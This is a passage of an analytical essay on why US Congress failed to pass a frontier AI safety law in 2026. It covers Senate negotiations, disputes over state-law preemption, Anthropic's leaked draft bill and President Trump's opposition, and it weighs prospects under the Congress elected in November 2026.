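The senators had not agreed on what the law should require. The draft would have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They were still debating how much power that would give the government.

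Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed what she saw as a light-touch approach. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she later published her own framework for catastrophic risks. A chair who wants a bipartisan markup usually needs the committee's senior member from the other party, so her absence was a warning sign that counting champions would not have revealed.

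Disagreements with Anthropic may have added to the delay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that these disagreements put the agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources.

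Anthropic had also given a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which leaked. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the draft, saying the Commerce Department should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported doing so. The blogger thezvi, who quoted Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered the draft far too weak to justify overriding state laws. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress to act, but a forecaster could infer little from this about whether they would accept the same text.

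Preemption was another obstacle. The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. Cantwell opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. The House package raised the same issue, and Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. As campaigners won more state laws, they had more protections to lose in a federal compromise.

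Congress also had very little time. On 21 July, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). By 11 September, the House had one week scheduled before the election and the Senate had three. In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

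Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the permitting bill also appeared in September and became law in December. That bill followed lengthy negotiations and had President Trump's support.

Trump opposed new AI rules. On 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) concluded that he probably would not sign a bill and that the legislation was unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. The accord may have given reluctant Republicans a reason to think a law was not urgent.

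Cruz publicly blamed the standstill on the lack of bipartisan agreement, not on the president, and the legislation stalled before markup, too early for a veto. But the lack of agreement is hard to separate from the president's likely opposition, because Republican senators had little reason to make painful concessions to Democrats for a bill he would probably reject. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, amid the alarm about AI.

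The same problem led to several rival bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a kill switch and a federal power to order shutdowns. Each bill had the bipartisan sponsorship that campaigners value, but none had enough support to reach the floor. More bipartisan bills can mean that an issue is gaining attention, but a forecaster should also check whether sponsors are withdrawing their own versions to support a single one.

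### How advocates won 99 to 1

AI safety advocates and their allies have won in Congress when defending existing policy. The clearest example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

The Trump administration and some of the world's richest companies supported the moratorium. Cruz, who led the effort, tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), because opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion programme, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a weaker version but withdrew her support after advocacy groups argued that it could still undo her state's protections for children and artists.

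Opponents of the moratorium on state AI enforcement included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Labour unions, religious organisations, conservative commentators and more than 100 consumer and children's groups also opposed it. This fits Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do better on heavily lobbied issues. Unlike an ordinary coalition of charities, this one included many people who held public office.

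This result is less typical, because defenders in the 98-issue study were much less likely to win if the administration was pushing for change. The defenders of state AI laws won despite such a push, and won again a few months later when supporters of the moratorium failed to get it into the defence bill. Hawley welcomed that outcome in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

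The 99 votes to remove the provision don't measure support for AI safety rules. Some of the 99 senators objected to losing broadband money or to interference with the states, and Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the provision, said in September 2026 that some rules drawn up by the industry could become law.

The defenders of state laws also had a much easier task than a campaign for a federal safety law has. They needed to win one vote on one amendment, and could stay united without agreeing on what an AI law should say. A federal safety law needs an agreed text, committee support, 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. So although the 2025 coalition was strong evidence that Congress would struggle to override state laws, it gave almost no reason to expect Congress to pass a safety law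 of its own.

### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and Klobuchar had succeeded together on another AI-related bill, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

| | Take It Down Act | Senate AI safety bill |
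|---|---|---|
| Lead senators | Cruz and Klobuchar | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
| Support from both parties | Yes | Yes, but without Cantwell |
| Text | Public since 2024 | Unpublished in mid-September 2026 |
| Harm | Already happening, with victims who could testify | Mostly feared for the future |
| Technology companies | Several in favour, including Meta | In favour of a law, but divided over its terms |
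| State laws | No major fight over preemption | Would have overridden some of them |
| White House | First lady campaigned for it, and Trump promised to sign | Trump said new rules were unnecessary |
| Result | Law in May 2025 | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

The two efforts shared champions and bipartisan leadership, so those markers can't explain their different results. If anything, the safety bill had the stronger team, because it included the majority leader.

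The White House's position is the most striking difference. Melania Trump held an event for the Take It Down Act at the Capitol in March 2025, and the president told Congress the next day that he looked forward to signing it. The bill's history suggests that White House support mattered. The Senate had passed it in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Months later, with the same lead senators and the first lady's support, it passed easily.

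But the bill also had more time in 2025, and its narrow subject would have made it easier to pass under any president. Few politicians wanted to defend the people it punished, and it placed little burden on AI developers. The president may have endorsed it partly because it was popular. As with the two California bills, one pair of cases isn't enough to tell which difference was decisive.

Earlier attempts at AI legislation show that White House support is not enough either. After issuing an executive order in 2023, President Biden's administration asked Congress for AI laws, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also wanted. In December 2024, Schumer said he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but Senate Republicans abandoned the talks after winning the election, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). A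 president's support seems to improve the odds considerably when a bill is ready and the other party wants it, but much less otherwise.

### What the election changed

By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the new House and held 56 in the new Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This is how the main markers compare:

| Marker | Autumn 2026 | From January 2027 |
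|---|---|---|
| Control of floor votes | Republicans, who scheduled none on frontier safety | Democrats |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Cruz in the chair, Cantwell outside the talks | A Democratic chair, with Cantwell next in line |
| Ending debate in the Senate | Needs votes from both parties | Needs at least 4 Republicans |
| President | Trump, opposed to new rules | The same |
| Overriding a veto | No realistic prospect | Needs about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate |
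| Agreement on preemption | None | None so far |

The election therefore removed some veto players but left the most important one in place. Two of the Senate bill's champions, Thune and Cruz, will also lose the power to decide what gets a markup or a floor vote, though they will still have votes and influence over other Republicans.

Public concern was high. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

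The exit poll is more useful for forecasting because it covered votes rather than opinions. But it combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Someone who voted because of a higher electricity bill may have no view on audits of frontier models. The new Congress could respond to these voters by passing a law on energy costs without addressing frontier safety.

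Some Democrats want a committee dedicated to AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in November to bring the Senate's scattered work together. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the Democratic leadership, supported the idea, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer won the contest on 1 December without saying whether he supported the committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions.

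A select committee would be a clear sign that leaders had put AI on the agenda. How well it predicted a law's passage would depend on its powers, because many select committees can hold hearings but can't send bills to the floor. The House has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties. A caucus can help members find allies, but it has no formal role in passing a bill.

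Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" and was more optimistic than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, expects Republican resistance to end suddenly once politicians see that it is untenable. There is some precedent for crises producing large bipartisan laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021–22, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. However, the president at the time wanted to sign all three.

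Sceptics put more weight on Congress's record. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that AI bills with bipartisan support also failed the last time Schumer led the Senate. They partly blame his closed-door forums, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Crowell & Moring think the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

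The chances of some federal AI law have probably improved, as optimists argue, but it is less clear that such a law would regulate frontier safety. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. That framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so Democrats could strike a deal on most of it without requiring any safety tests.

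The Frontier Act already shows how difficult the trade-offs are. In November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard, and to add audits when companies use AI to build more advanced AI. These changes answer safety groups' main objection, but Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The bill could then pass a Democratic House with no Republican votes, which would make House passage weaker evidence than usual that it would become law.

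The chip export restrictions suggest that adding measures to the annual defence bill may be another way around the president's opposition. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from the bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December 2026, three tougher measures were approved by the last committee chair whose consent they needed. A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had increased support for them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the chip measures.

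The final text of the FY 2027 defense policy bill was not yet public on 4 December, so a late addition on frontier safety remained possible. The closest provision in the version the House passed in July was an incident reporting programme for AI used by the Defense Department itself, as described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Safety campaigners could try to attach broader rules to next year's bill, but supporters of preemption can use that bill too.
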